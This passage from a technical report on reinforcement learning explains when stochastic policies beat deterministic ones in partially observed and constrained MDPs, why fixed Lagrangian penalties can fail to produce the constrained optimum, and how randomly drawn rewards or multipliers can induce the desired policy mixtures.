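An agent that repeats one action soon reaches the state where that action fails, and stays there. An agent that chooses its action by coin toss always gets out eventually. Singh and colleagues point out that increasing R makes the advantage of the coin toss over any deterministic memoryless policy arbitrarily large. Increasing R also does this to the gap between the coin toss and an agent that can see the state.

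They compare the fair coin only with deterministic policies, but a short original calculation shows that it also beats every other probability. Let p be the probability of the action that works in the first state. The agent leaves the first state with probability p at each step and the second with probability 1 − p, so in the long run it spends a share 1 − p of its time in the first and p in the second. It earns (2p − 1)R per step on average in the first state and the negative of that in the second. The long-run average is

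(1 − p)(2p − 1)R − p(2p − 1)R = −(2p − 1)²R

This is zero at p = ½ and negative everywhere else, because the more the agent favours one action, the more time it spends in the state where that action fails. Choosing p = ½ is also the only optimum for discounted value if the agent is equally likely to start in either state. If it always starts in the first state, the best p rises to about 0.53 with γ = 0.9. When γ is one third or less, the first step matters so much that the agent should always take the action that works in the first state.

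Alice can even get her 70/30 split this way. Suppose A works in the first state and B in the second, and the only rewards are penalties of 7 for taking B in the first state and 3 for taking A in the second. The average penalty per step is 7(1 − p)² + 3p², whose only minimum is at p = 0.7. The average penalty is 2.1 there, compared with 3 for always A and 7 for always B. This construction is also original. It works only because the penalties depend on a difference between the states that Bob can't see.

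The polytope argument fails here because memoryless policies no longer fill the polytope. The ratio of A to B must be the same in both states, which means that

ν(1, A) ν(2, B) = ν(1, B) ν(2, A)

The average of two occupancies that satisfy this equation can fail to satisfy it. In the long run, "always A" spends all its time taking A in the second state, and "always B" spends all its time taking B in the first. The average of their occupancies puts no time on the correct action in either state, whereas the fair coin's occupancy puts a quarter of the time on each of the four state-action pairs. The possible occupancies form a curve, and a linear function can have its only maximum partway along a curve. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) proves that partial observation generally adds polynomial constraints of this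 kind to the linear ones of an MDP.

The exception disappears if the agent has enough memory. In the two-state example, alternating the actions earns at least 8 and requires remembering only one bit. An agent with unlimited memory can use its observations to track how likely each state is. Treating this list of probabilities as the state turns the problem into an MDP, where randomising is never strictly better. Singh and colleagues concede that the only reason to consider just memoryless policies is to save computation. This is a serious reason because, as Müller and Montúfar note, no algorithm can find the best policy with memory for every POMDP that runs indefinitely. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, but *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, 1994) offers a tractable method of searching among stochastic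 memoryless policies.

### How much randomness a memoryless agent needs

The agent needs to randomise only where its observation is ambiguous, meaning that it fits more than one state. In *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) measure a policy's randomness by counting the actions that have positive probability after each observation and adding up the counts. A deterministic policy has one such action per observation. They prove that some optimal memoryless policy exceeds the deterministic total by at most |U|(|A| − 1), where |U| is the number of ambiguous observations and |A| is the number of actions. They also construct environments in which no optimal memoryless policy has a smaller total. The two-state example has one ambiguous observation and two actions, so the bound allows one extra action, which the coin toss uses.

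*Geometry of Policy Improvement* (Montúfar and Rauh, 2017) shows that if an observation could come from at most k states, the agent needs to randomise among at most k actions for that observation. If two states produce the same observation, two actions are enough, even if a hundred are available.

An example from Montúfar and colleagues reaches this limit for any number of states. The agent cannot tell the n states apart, and each state has a different correct action. The correct action gives a reward of 1 and sends the agent to a random state. Every other action gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it is. The best memoryless policy chooses uniformly among all n actions.

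Montúfar and colleagues also describe a maze in which two cells look the same but the agent needs to go east in one and west in the other. Any deterministic memoryless policy traps the agent in a loop, so it never reaches the reward. In this maze the bound allows six extra actions, whereas describing every stochastic policy takes 30 parameters. They trained five families of policies on the maze, with between 2 and 30 parameters. The best results came from a family with 23 parameters, the smallest that contained a nearly optimal policy. The experiment used one small maze and five runs per family, but it suggests that knowing how little randomness is needed can make learning easier.

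### Opponents who respond

The well-known advice to play rock-paper-scissors at random is consistent with the impossibility result, even though the game's payoffs are fixed, because the advice depends on how the opponent responds. Suppose the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, whatever the player does. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, paper earns 0.1 per round on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.1, so the player should always choose paper. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, every strategy earns 0 on average, so playing uniformly is no better than any other strategy. Szepesvári explains that uniform play has an advantage only when the opponent can reoptimise.

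To see how this changes the calculation, let the player choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities x, y and z. The player's average payoff is

```
y − z   if the opponent plays rock
z − x   if the opponent plays paper
x − y   if the opponent plays scissors
```

An opponent who knows these probabilities will choose the move that gives the player the lowest payoff. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the lowest is negative unless all three are zero, which happens only when x = y = z = ⅓. Uniform play is therefore the only strategy that can't lose on average. Each payoff is linear in the player's probabilities, but the minimum of several linear functions can have a peak in the middle.

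Singh and colleagues compare this to their own example because the player doesn't know the opponent's move and so lacks part of the state. Memory can make randomness unnecessary here too, if the opponent is simple enough. If the opponent is a program that predicts the next move from past moves by a fixed rule, a player who knows the rule and remembers the past moves can work out the prediction and beat it every time. Randomness is strictly better only if the opponent can adapt to the player's strategy itself.

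## Constraints: when no per-step penalty yields the optimal policy

A designer who wants to maximise one quantity while keeping another above a minimum may need a stochastic policy, even if randomness is not one of her goals. Examples in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* include a government trying to limit the spread of a virus without halting the economy, and driverless-car software that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

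A *constrained MDP* states such a problem directly. It has a main reward r₀, further rewards r₁, …, r_n, and a threshold θ_i for each further reward. If V_i(π) is the value of policy π under r_i, the problem is to

```
maximise    V₀(π)
subject to  V_i(π) ≥ θ_i    for i = 1, …, n
```

A limit on a cost has the same form, because a cost of at most 5 is a reward of at least −5. A policy that meets every threshold is *feasible*. The thresholds apply to expected totals, so Bob may fall short on some runs if he makes up for it on others.

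Since value is linear in the occupancy measure ν, the constrained problem is a linear program:

```
maximise    Σ ν(s, a) r₀(s, a)
subject to  the occupancy equations, one per state
            ν(s, a) ≥ 0
            Σ ν(s, a) r_i(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ) θ_i    for i = 1, …, n
```

A computer can solve this linear program in polynomial time and compute the policy from the solution. Each threshold makes a flat cut through the polytope of possible occupancies. The program still has an optimal solution at a corner, but a cut creates new corners partway along the old edges, and these new corners correspond to randomised policies.

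### An example with two states

In an example from Szepesvári, an agent starts on the left with probability b and on the right otherwise. On the left it can stay or move right, and on the right it can only stay. The main reward is 0 for staying on the left and 1 for moving or for staying on the right. The second reward is the same except that moving gives −1, and its threshold is 0. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

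Let p be the probability of staying when on the left. The two values are

```
V₀ = b(1 − p) + (1 − b) = 1 − bp
V₁ = b(p − 1) + (1 − b) = 1 − 2b + bp
```

The main value falls as p rises, so the agent should choose the smallest p that meets the threshold. If b is greater than 0.5, this is p = (2b − 1)/b. With b = 0.8 the possibilities are:

| Policy on the left | Main value | Second value | Feasible |
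|---|---|---|---|
| Always move (p = 0) | 1 | −0.6 | no |
| Stay with probability 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 | yes |
| Always stay (p = 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |

The only feasible deterministic policy, always staying, earns half as much as the best stochastic one. With b = 0.51, for example, always staying earns 0.49, the lowest main value of any policy, while the best stochastic policy earns 0.98, almost as much as an agent with no constraint.

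The best policy also depends on where the agent is likely to start, whereas in an ordinary MDP some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. In this example, the best p is one third when b = 0.6 and three quarters when b = 0.8, so Alice must know b to say what the agent should do on the left.

### One extra action per constraint

With n thresholds, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, however large the environment. This is because a corner solution of a linear program has no more positive variables than the program has constraints, not counting the conditions that variables can't be negative. If the corresponding policy visits m states, at most m + n entries of its occupancy measure are positive. Each visited state has at least one positive entry, which leaves at most n extra actions across all states. Szepesvári credits the bound on randomised states to Altman's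 book on constrained MDPs.

Feinberg and Shwartz prove the same bound for infinitely many states in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*. They also show that Bob can stop randomising after some number of steps and follow a fixed deterministic policy from then on, without losing value. His overall policy, including the switch, has to depend on time as well as the state.

For long-run averages, the bound requires an additional assumption. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves it for environments where every deterministic policy settles into a single group of recurring states. The same paper shows that with only one constraint, Bob can avoid randomness by switching between deterministic policies in a round-robin, provided he can remember where he is in the rotation.

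### The tempting argument

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a single reward, so it would be convenient to convert the thresholds into bonuses and penalties. The standard tool for this is the *Lagrangian*, which adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + Σ_i λ_i (V_i(π) − θ_i)

For fixed multipliers, this is the value of the single Markov reward r₀ + Σ_i λ_i r_i, minus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. Each multiplier λ_i sets how much a unit of the constraint reward r_i counts relative to a unit of the main reward r₀.

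Solving the constrained problem is the same as maximising L against an opponent who sees Bob's policy and then picks the multipliers that make L as small as possible. If Bob misses a threshold, the opponent can raise the multiplier for that threshold without limit and push L towards minus infinity. If Bob meets every threshold, the opponent can do no better than set the multipliers to zero, which makes L equal to V₀.

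Alice cannot ensure that Bob finds the best feasible policy just by fixing the multipliers at the opponent's best choice, λ*, and giving him the combined reward. Szepesvári calls the belief that she can the "scalarization fallacy". With the multipliers fixed, Bob has an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. But in the two-state example, every deterministic policy is either infeasible or worse than the best stochastic one.

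### No duality gap, but a tie

Even when no per-step penalty yields the optimal policy, the Lagrangian gives the correct optimal value. For any multipliers λ, let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. A feasible policy has V_i(π) ≥ θ_i, so its L is at least V₀(π), which makes d(λ) an upper bound on the constrained optimum. The best multipliers minimise this bound, and any difference between the minimum and the constrained optimum is called a *duality gap*. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, stress that constrained problems of this kind have no such gap, even though value is not a concave function of the action probabilities. In a finite environment, this follows from linear programming duality.

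The two-state example shows how the bound can be exact and still not help. Its combined reward is 1 − λ for moving, 0 for staying on the left and 1 + λ for staying on the right. With b = 0.8, an original calculation gives

```
always move:   L = 1 − 0.6λ
always stay:   L = 0.2 + 0.2λ
```

Because L is linear in p, d(λ) is the larger of these two numbers. It is lowest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.4, the value of the best feasible policy. But at λ = 1, moving and staying on the left both give a reward of 0, so every p is optimal. The agent always moves if λ is slightly lower and always stays if it is slightly higher.

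Because λ* = 1 for every b between 0.5 and 1, the combined reward stays the same over that range while the best p rises from 0 to 1. No agent could therefore work out from this reward which p Alice wants.

The constrained optimum π* is always among the policies that maximise the combined reward at λ*. Its L is at least V₀(π*), and since there is no duality gap, V₀(π*) is the highest L any policy can reach. The faulty step is to assume the converse, that every maximiser at λ* solves the constrained problem. If π* has to randomise, it isn't a corner of the polytope, so it ties with at least two deterministic policies on combined reward. Szepesvári compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays uniformly at random.

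Knowing λ* still helps someone compute the policy. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, consider agents that must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost while keeping other costs within limits. Their algorithm searches for the best multipliers by solving a series of unconstrained problems. In a further step, it finds all the deterministic policies that tie and mixes them in proportions that satisfy the limits. It solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems, compared with 808 for the best earlier methods. In Szepesvári's example, always moving has a second value of −0.6 and always staying has 0.2, so a mixture of one quarter of the first policy and three quarters of the second meets the threshold of 0 exactly. But the mixing step uses the limits, and an agent that receives only the combined reward doesn't know them.

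### The monitoring problem

The same failure occurs in a more natural example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, which is larger than Szepesvári's and covers more than one step. An agent has to monitor two regions, R₁ and R₂, connected only through a third, R₀. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It should spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. Value here means the long-run average per step.

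The requirements leave at most one third of the time for R₀. The agent reaches this limit by tossing a fair coin in every region to choose between the two actions, so that it spends a third of its time in each region. No deterministic policy is feasible, because an agent that starts in R₀ and always makes the same choice there never visits one of the other two regions.

Suppose Alice converts the two requirements into bonuses. Apart from a constant, Bob receives 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. What he does depends on how the multipliers compare with 1 and with each other. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues leave out two boundary cases, which the following table includes:

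| Multipliers | Bob's optimal behaviour | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R₀ after every visit elsewhere | R₁ and R₂ together get half his time, but need two thirds |
| One equal to 1, the other below 1 | Spend all his time in R₀ and the region with the higher bonus, in any proportion he can achieve | The remaining region gets no time |
| One above 1 and higher than the other | Stay in the region with the higher bonus | The other two regions get no time |
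| Equal and above 1 | Settle in R₁ or R₂ and never return | R₀ gets no time |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything | All policies tie |

When both multipliers are below 1, Bob prefers R₀, but he has to leave it after each step, so he spends half his time there, the most he can. If one bonus is higher than the other, he spends the remaining half in the region with the higher bonus. If the bonuses are equal, he can divide that half between R₁ and R₂ however he likes, but even an equal split gives each only a quarter of his time.

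If the multipliers are equal and above 1, Bob could toss a coin once at the start in R₀, go to R₁ or R₂ depending on the result, and stay there for good. This policy is technically feasible because the constraints are thresholds on expected values, and each of the two regions gets half of his time on average over many runs. But his long-run share of time in R₀ is zero, and in any single run he neglects one of the regions that Alice wanted him to monitor.

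Only λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 remains. Every step then gives a reward of 1, and subtracting the constant (λ₁ + λ₂)/3 leaves 1/3, the correct optimal value for time in R₀. So again there is no duality gap. But the best multipliers make every policy optimal, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call it a tautology that the right policy is among them. A tiny error in the multipliers can also change behaviour greatly. With λ₁ = 1.001 and λ₂ = 1, for example, Bob stays in R₁ forever.

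Adding bonuses for particular actions wouldn't help, because any fixed Markov reward has a deterministic optimal policy and no deterministic policy is feasible here. Alice can get around this only by varying the reward Bob faces. For example, the multipliers could change as he acts, or she could draw them at random and show him the result.

The problem also shows why the bound on randomness needs its extra assumption for long-run averages. Suppose Bob is memoryless, starts in R₀ and chooses R₁ there with probability q. For the three shares to be equal, he must leave R₁ with probability q and R₂ with probability 1 − q. If q were 0 or 1, he would never reach one of the regions, so every optimal memoryless policy randomises in all three. Such a policy uses three extra actions for two constraints. The assumption fails because, under a policy of staying in R₁ and R₂ once there, Bob can end up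 permanently in either one. If he has memory, he needs no randomness, since he can repeat the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂. These two observations are original.

### When a fixed penalty does work

A fixed multiplier works if the combined reward at λ* has only one optimal policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this policy must be the constrained optimum, because the constrained optimum always maximises the combined reward at λ*. A sole optimal policy is deterministic, so this case arises only when the constrained optimum is deterministic.

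An original argument suggests that this is uncommon when the thresholds are fixed in advance. Suppose Bob could earn more of the main reward without the constraints. The best feasible policy then meets at least one threshold exactly, because otherwise Bob could shift his occupancy slightly towards that of the unconstrained optimum, earn more and remain feasible. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a deterministic policy can meet each threshold exactly at only finitely many values of that threshold. If no threshold is set to one of those values, Bob must randomise. In Szepesvári's example with b = 0.8, raising the threshold from 0 to exactly 0.2 would make "always stay" the constrained optimum, and any λ above 1 would then express it.

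A per-step penalty is much more useful to Alice if her thresholds are negotiable. If Bob's policy maximises r₀ + λr₁, no other policy can do better on r₀ and at least as well on r₁, because its combined value would be higher. Bob's policy therefore solves the constrained problem whose threshold is that policy's own value on r₁. Alice can try different multipliers until she gets a policy whose value on r₁ she can accept. Designers who tune penalties by hand are in effect doing this, which is reasonable when the threshold was only a rough guess.

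Tuning the multiplier λ can still miss a policy the designer would have liked. Suppose three actions have main rewards of 10, 4 and 0, and second rewards of 0, 4 and 10. The middle action is a sensible compromise, but its combined reward is 4 + 4λ, which is always less than the larger of 10 and 10λ, so no multiplier will make the agent choose it.

### Penalties that depend on the cost so far

Alice may want a limit to hold on every run, not just on average. For example, an electric car should never run out of charge between charging stations. Whether the next step is safe depends on how much charge the car has already used, so the state has to include that amount.

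In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), Jiang, Mai and colleagues add the accumulated cost to the state. Bob gets no penalty as long as the total cost of a run stays within the limit. If it goes over, his penalty is λ times the whole cost of the run, including the part from before he crossed the limit. They prove that when λ is infinite, Bob's optimal policy is the best one that never exceeds the limit, assuming such a policy exists. In a finite problem, a large enough finite λ has the same effect.

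A fixed penalty can succeed when limits must hold at every step, because randomness has no advantage there. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that whenever a randomised solution to such a problem exists, a deterministic one achieves the same value.

When the limit is on expected cost, however, Jiang and colleagues prove only that every sufficiently large penalty yields a feasible policy, not that this policy is the best feasible one. An example in the published version of their paper, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, shows that it need not be. In the example, an agent with an expected-cost limit of 4 chooses among three routes. Two have reward 8 and cost 5, and the third has reward 3 and cost 3.

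An ordinary Lagrangian penalty applies to all three routes, so the agent prefers the third when 3 − 3λ > 8 − 5λ, which means λ > 2.5. A penalty on accumulated cost applies only to the two routes that exceed the limit, so the agent prefers the third when 3 > 8 − 5λ, which means λ > 1. Jiang and colleagues present the lower multiplier as an advantage because the agent behaves safely with a milder penalty.

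If the limit applies to expected cost, however, the best policy takes one of the expensive routes half the time, for an expected cost of exactly 4 and an expected reward of 5.5. Under either penalty, an agent earns 8 by breaking the limit or 3 by always taking the third route, and the routes tie at the multiplier where it switches. Jiang and colleagues require the agent to give each route a probability of at least 0.1, which raises the safe policy's reward to 4, still well below 5.5. They don't make this comparison. The argument about ties still applies if the accumulated cost is added to the state, because the result is just a larger MDP.

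In experiments on an eight-by-eight grid with costly pits, both of their algorithms kept the average cost within the limit after about 1,000 episodes, while two rival methods for constrained problems did not. Each result is an average over five runs. This is some evidence that the penalties help agents find feasible policies with good rewards, but the experiments don't measure how far these policies are from the constrained optimum.

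Alice might also accept a small probability α of exceeding the limit. Jiang and colleagues show that if she makes the penalty for a run that exceeds the limit depend on its number of steps instead of its cost, Bob's policy is exactly optimal for some α. This α depends on the multiplier λ, so Alice again has to adjust λ and check which α results.

### Insisting on a deterministic policy

Given the objections to randomness in practice, Alice might ask for the best deterministic policy that meets her thresholds. It earns less reward than the best randomised policy, as in the two-state example, and is much harder to find. Feinberg proves in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding an optimal deterministic policy is NP-hard. Szepesvári shows that even deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard.

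The proof uses a classic puzzle: given N towns joined by one-way roads, is there a round trip that visits every town exactly once? Make each town a state and each road out of it an action, and give a reward of 1 for leaving the home town and 0 otherwise. A deterministic policy either never returns home, for a total of 1, or returns every m steps, for a total of

1 + γ^m + γ^(2m) + … = 1/(1 − γ^m)

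On the way home it can't pass through the same town twice, because it would take the same road again and loop forever. So it visits exactly m different towns per trip. Alice sets two constraints that together require the total to be exactly 1/(1 − γ^N). A deterministic policy meets them only if m = N, so any method of finding such a policy would also solve the puzzle.

If Bob may randomise, the linear program can be used to check quickly whether the constraints are feasible. But the answer no longer solves the puzzle, because a stochastic policy can reach the same expected total by mixing trips of different lengths. The linear program also requires all the rewards to have the same discount factor. Szepesvári reports that checking feasibility can be NP-hard again if the constraints have different discount factors.

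*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that finding an optimal policy under a limit that must hold at every step is NP-hard, even with one state and two actions. The proof is a reduction from the knapsack problem, in which one must choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each step corresponds to taking or leaving one item. With two or more such limits, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, so accepting a slightly suboptimal policy doesn't make the problem easier.

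Approximation can help when the best policy is hard to find but a feasible one is not. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives a method for computing near-optimal deterministic policies, and cites cars that change lanes at random as a reason to avoid stochastic ones. The method covers limits on expected cost as well as limits that must hold at every step or with certainty. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the inverse of the permitted error, so halving that error multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor.

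## Randomised rewards: what a random draw adds and when it is needed

Alice can leave part of the reward to chance. Suppose she pays Bob 1 for one of two actions, A or B, and 0 for the other, and a random draw decides which action earns the 1. The draw picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and Bob knows these probabilities. His best behaviour depends on whether he sees the draw before he acts and on how long it stays in force. With γ = 0.9, an original calculation gives:

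| The draw | Bob's best behaviour | Discounted share of A | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, new at every step | Always A | 100% | 7 |
| Shown at the start, fixed for the run | A throughout in 70% of runs, B throughout in the rest | 70% | 10 |
| Shown before each action, new at every step | A on 70% of steps | 70% | 10 |
| Hidden, fixed for the run | A once, then whichever action pays | 73% | 9.7 |

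If Alice shows Bob the draw, she gets the 70/30 split that no fixed reward could make strictly best. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result because a draw Bob can see is part of the state. Bob always takes the one best action for each combination of state and draw. The randomness comes from Alice, so his behaviour looks random only to someone who can't see the draw.

### Hidden noise

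Suppose the reward R_t at each step is random, with a distribution that depends only on the current state and action, and Bob doesn't see it until he has acted. Write r̄(s, a) for its mean. Then

E[Σ_t γ^t R_t] = E[Σ_t γ^t E[R_t | s_t, a_t]] = E[Σ_t γ^t r̄(s_t, a_t)]

The right-hand side is the value of the same policy under the fixed reward r̄, so the noise doesn't change any policy's value, and all the limits on fixed rewards apply to r̄. Abel and colleagues assume deterministic rewards and leave more general settings to future work, but this equation shows that hidden noise of this kind would not change their results.

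The argument holds only for agents that maximise expected return. Suppose action A gives a reward of 0 or 2.2 with equal probability and action B always gives 1. A has the higher mean, 1.1. But an agent that values a reward of x at √x gets an average value of 0.74 from A and 1 from B, so it prefers B. Noise can thus change which action a risk-averse agent takes. The noise still doesn't make this agent randomise, because the agent's expected utility is linear in the probability of choosing A.

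Noise also affects an agent that has to learn the means from limited experience. Suppose Bob tries each action 100 times, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and then settles on the action with the higher average. If A's true mean is higher by 0.074, he settles on A with probability 0.7, so if Alice trained many copies of Bob, about 70% would choose A. This share rises with more data. With 1,000 tries of each action, about 95% would choose A, and with enough data nearly all would.

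### One revealed draw per run

Suppose instead that Alice draws a whole reward function at the start of each run and shows it to Bob. He then follows the best policy for that reward until the run ends, so over many runs his behaviour is a mixture of deterministic policies.

Such mixtures can match the occupancy measure of any policy π in a finite environment. The proof combines standard facts, most of them from earlier sections:

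1. The occupancy ν of π is a point in the polytope of possible occupancies, so it is a weighted average of corners, ν = α₁ν₁ + … + α_kν_k, with positive weights that add up to 1.
2. Each corner ν_i is the occupancy of a deterministic policy d_i. A reward of 1 for the action that d_i names and 0 for any other action makes d_i the only optimum, up to choices in states it never reaches.
3. Alice draws the reward for d_i with probability α_i and shows it to Bob, who follows d_i. His expected occupancy is α₁ν₁ + … + α_kν_k, which is ν.

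The last step works because drawing a policy at the start averages the policies' occupancies. *Double Duality* (2024) takes this construction from Altman's book on constrained MDPs. Because value is linear in occupancy, under every Markov reward Bob's average value over many runs equals π's value.

*Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) points out that a single policy can produce the same occupancy as a mixture of policies, which follows from the first section's method of turning an occupancy into a policy. The random draw therefore creates no new occupancies. It adds an incentive, because Bob now strictly prefers to do his part in producing an occupancy that he would at best have been indifferent to under a fixed reward.

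Two behaviours with the same occupancy can differ greatly. In the workshop example with γ = 0.9, the robot that tosses a coin at every step has the same occupancy as a mixture that stays forever with probability 1/11 and leaves at once with probability 10/11. The coin-tossing robot always leaves eventually, after two steps on average. The robot with the drawn reward follows the mixture, so it either leaves on the first step or never leaves. Alice can use either robot if she cares only about discounted averages, but she can't use the mixture if she needs the robot to leave eventually.

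Alice doesn't need many rewards. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in a polytope of dimension D is a weighted average of at most D + 1 of its corners. The occupancy polytope has dimension at most |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, 31 rewards are therefore enough, even though there are over a million deterministic policies.

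For a constrained problem with n thresholds, n + 1 rewards are enough however large the environment is. To see this, let α_d be the probability of drawing the reward for the deterministic policy d, and choose these probabilities by the linear program

```
maximise    Σ α_d V₀(d)
subject to  Σ α_d V_i(d) ≥ θ_i    for i = 1, …, n
            Σ α_d = 1,  α_d ≥ 0
```

By the earlier counting argument, some optimal solution has at most n + 1 positive probabilities, one for each constraint other than α_d ≥ 0. Listing every deterministic policy is impractical in a large environment, but Alice can first solve the smaller linear program for the best occupancy and then write it as a weighted average of corners.

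### Drawing the multipliers

Alice can only write a reward that copies a policy if she already knows the policy. In a constrained problem, she can often keep the original rewards, draw only the multipliers at random, and leave Bob to work out what to do.

In the two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8. At the best fixed multiplier, λ = 1, it is indifferent between moving and staying. Alice can instead draw λ = 0.5 with probability ¼ and λ = 1.5 with probability ¾, and show the agent the result. The agent moves when λ = 0.5 and stays when λ = 1.5, so the expected main value is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.2 = 0.4 and the expected second value is ¼ × (−0.6) + ¾ × 0.2 = 0. These are the values of the best feasible policy.

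The average multiplier in this draw is 1.25, and a fixed multiplier of 1.25 would make the agent always stay. The draw is therefore not a noisy version of a correct fixed multiplier. Any multiplier below 1 could replace 0.5, and any above 1 could replace 1.5. Alice does have to get the probabilities right, but no fixed multiplier she could choose was precise enough.

Whether Alice can always draw multipliers, or sometimes needs to draw entirely different rewards, depends on the *Pareto-optimal* policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one of the rewards and at least as well on the rest. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* proves that every Pareto-optimal corner is best for some weighted sum of the rewards with all weights positive, and that with K rewards, mixtures of at most K such deterministic policies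 are enough. A constrained problem has a main reward and n others, so K = n + 1, as in the linear program above.

These proofs cover long-run averages in environments that always settle into one group of recurring states. The geometric argument also applies to discounted value, an extension that is original to this report. If a constrained problem has a solution, at least one solution is Pareto optimal. Alice can therefore reach a constrained optimum by randomly drawing one of at most n + 1 sets of positive multipliers, adjusting each set slightly if two policies with different values tie.

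The monitoring problem does not satisfy the assumption about recurring states, but a direct calculation solves it. Alice draws one of two pairs of bonuses (λ₁, λ₂) for steps in R₁ and R₂ and shows it to Bob, while a step in R₀ always pays 1:

| Multipliers | Probability | Bob's best behaviour | R₀ | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | ⅔ | Alternate between R₀ and R₁ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| (0, 2) | ⅓ | Go to R₂ and stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
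| Expected share of time | | | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

With the first pair, alternating between R₀ and R₁ earns an average of 0.55 per step, while alternating between R₀ and R₂ earns 0.5 and staying in R₁ earns 0.1. With the second pair, staying in R₂ earns 2 per step, far more than any alternative. Each pair gives Bob only one optimal pattern of long-run visits. Averaged over the random draw, he spends a third of his time in each region. The bound allows three draws for two constraints, but two are enough here. This solution is original. It meets the requirements only on average over runs, since in any single run Bob neglects at least one region.

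The result isn't sensitive to the exact multipliers. The first pair can be any two numbers below 1 with λ₁ larger than λ₂, and the second can be any pair in which λ₂ is larger than both 1 and λ₁. Errors in the probabilities change the result proportionately. If Alice draws the first pair with probability 0.65 instead of ⅔, R₁'s share of the time falls from 33.3% to 32.5%.

Algorithms for constrained problems produce mixtures of this kind, though their designers don't usually describe them as random rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) consider an agent whose behaviour yields several measurements, such as how far it travels and how often it hits a rock. The expected measurements must lie in a given convex set, one that contains every weighted average of its points. Such constraints include ordinary thresholds and requirements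 such as visiting all parts of a grid about equally often.

The algorithm runs for T rounds. In each round it weights the measurements according to how the earlier policies missed the target set, and combines them into a single reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method then finds a policy that is close to optimal for that reward. The algorithm outputs all T policies, and the agent picks one uniformly at random before each run and follows it to the end. If each round's policy is exactly optimal and a solution exists, the distance between the expected measurements under this random choice and the target set shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so four times as many rounds halve the bound on that distance.

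Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, use the same structure when the agent must learn only from a fixed set of past data, which may come from policies that broke the constraints. Each round's policy minimises a main cost plus weighted constraint costs, and the algorithm stops when the mixture's estimated distance from optimal falls below a tolerance. They tested it on a navigation task with a safety constraint and on a simulated racing car that had to drive smoothly and keep to its lane.

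In both algorithms, each policy in the mixture is at least approximately the best response to one set of weights. Alice could therefore draw one of the T sets of weights, show it to Bob and let him find the policy. The expected result would be the same, provided he breaks ties as the algorithm did. The mixture will usually contain far more policies than the n + 1 that a constrained problem needs, because it keeps one from every round.

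Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call it impractical to store all these policies when each is a large set of learned parameters. They instead train one policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input, using randomly sampled states and multipliers. In a version of the monitoring problem on a ten-by-ten square with four regions, they trained such a policy for a million iterations. When they set one region's multiplier to 5 and the others to zero, the policy moved towards that region. When they made two multipliers large, it moved into either of the two regions. After training, they adjust the multipliers as the agent acts instead of drawing them, but the same training would prepare Bob for a revealed draw.

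### A new draw before every action

With one draw per run, Alice gets the right averages over many runs. If she wants the randomness within each run, she can draw again at every step and show Bob the result before he acts.

The simplest method is to sample an action from the target policy π for the current state, show it to Bob, and give him a reward of 1 if he takes it and 0 otherwise. Whenever he takes a different action, he misses a reward that he can't make up, so his only optimal behaviour is to match the samples.

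This reproduces the probability of every sequence of states and actions under π, as well as its occupancy. The reason is that in every state he reaches, Bob takes each action with the probability that π assigns to it, whatever happened before. The robot that tosses a coin at every step leaves after two steps on average, as it should. In the monitoring problem, Alice can toss a fair coin before each move, show Bob the result and pay him for matching it. Over a single long run, he then spends a third of his time in each region. The method also works if π depends on the history, as long as Alice keeps track of that history. The argument is original, but it is a small extension of the reward that copies a deterministic policy.

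Like that reward, it has the drawback that Alice must already know the policy. This may be acceptable to someone who has computed the policy and needs an agent to carry it out.

A second method leaves the choice to Bob but makes the payments vary. For each action a, Alice pays

log π(a | s) + G_a

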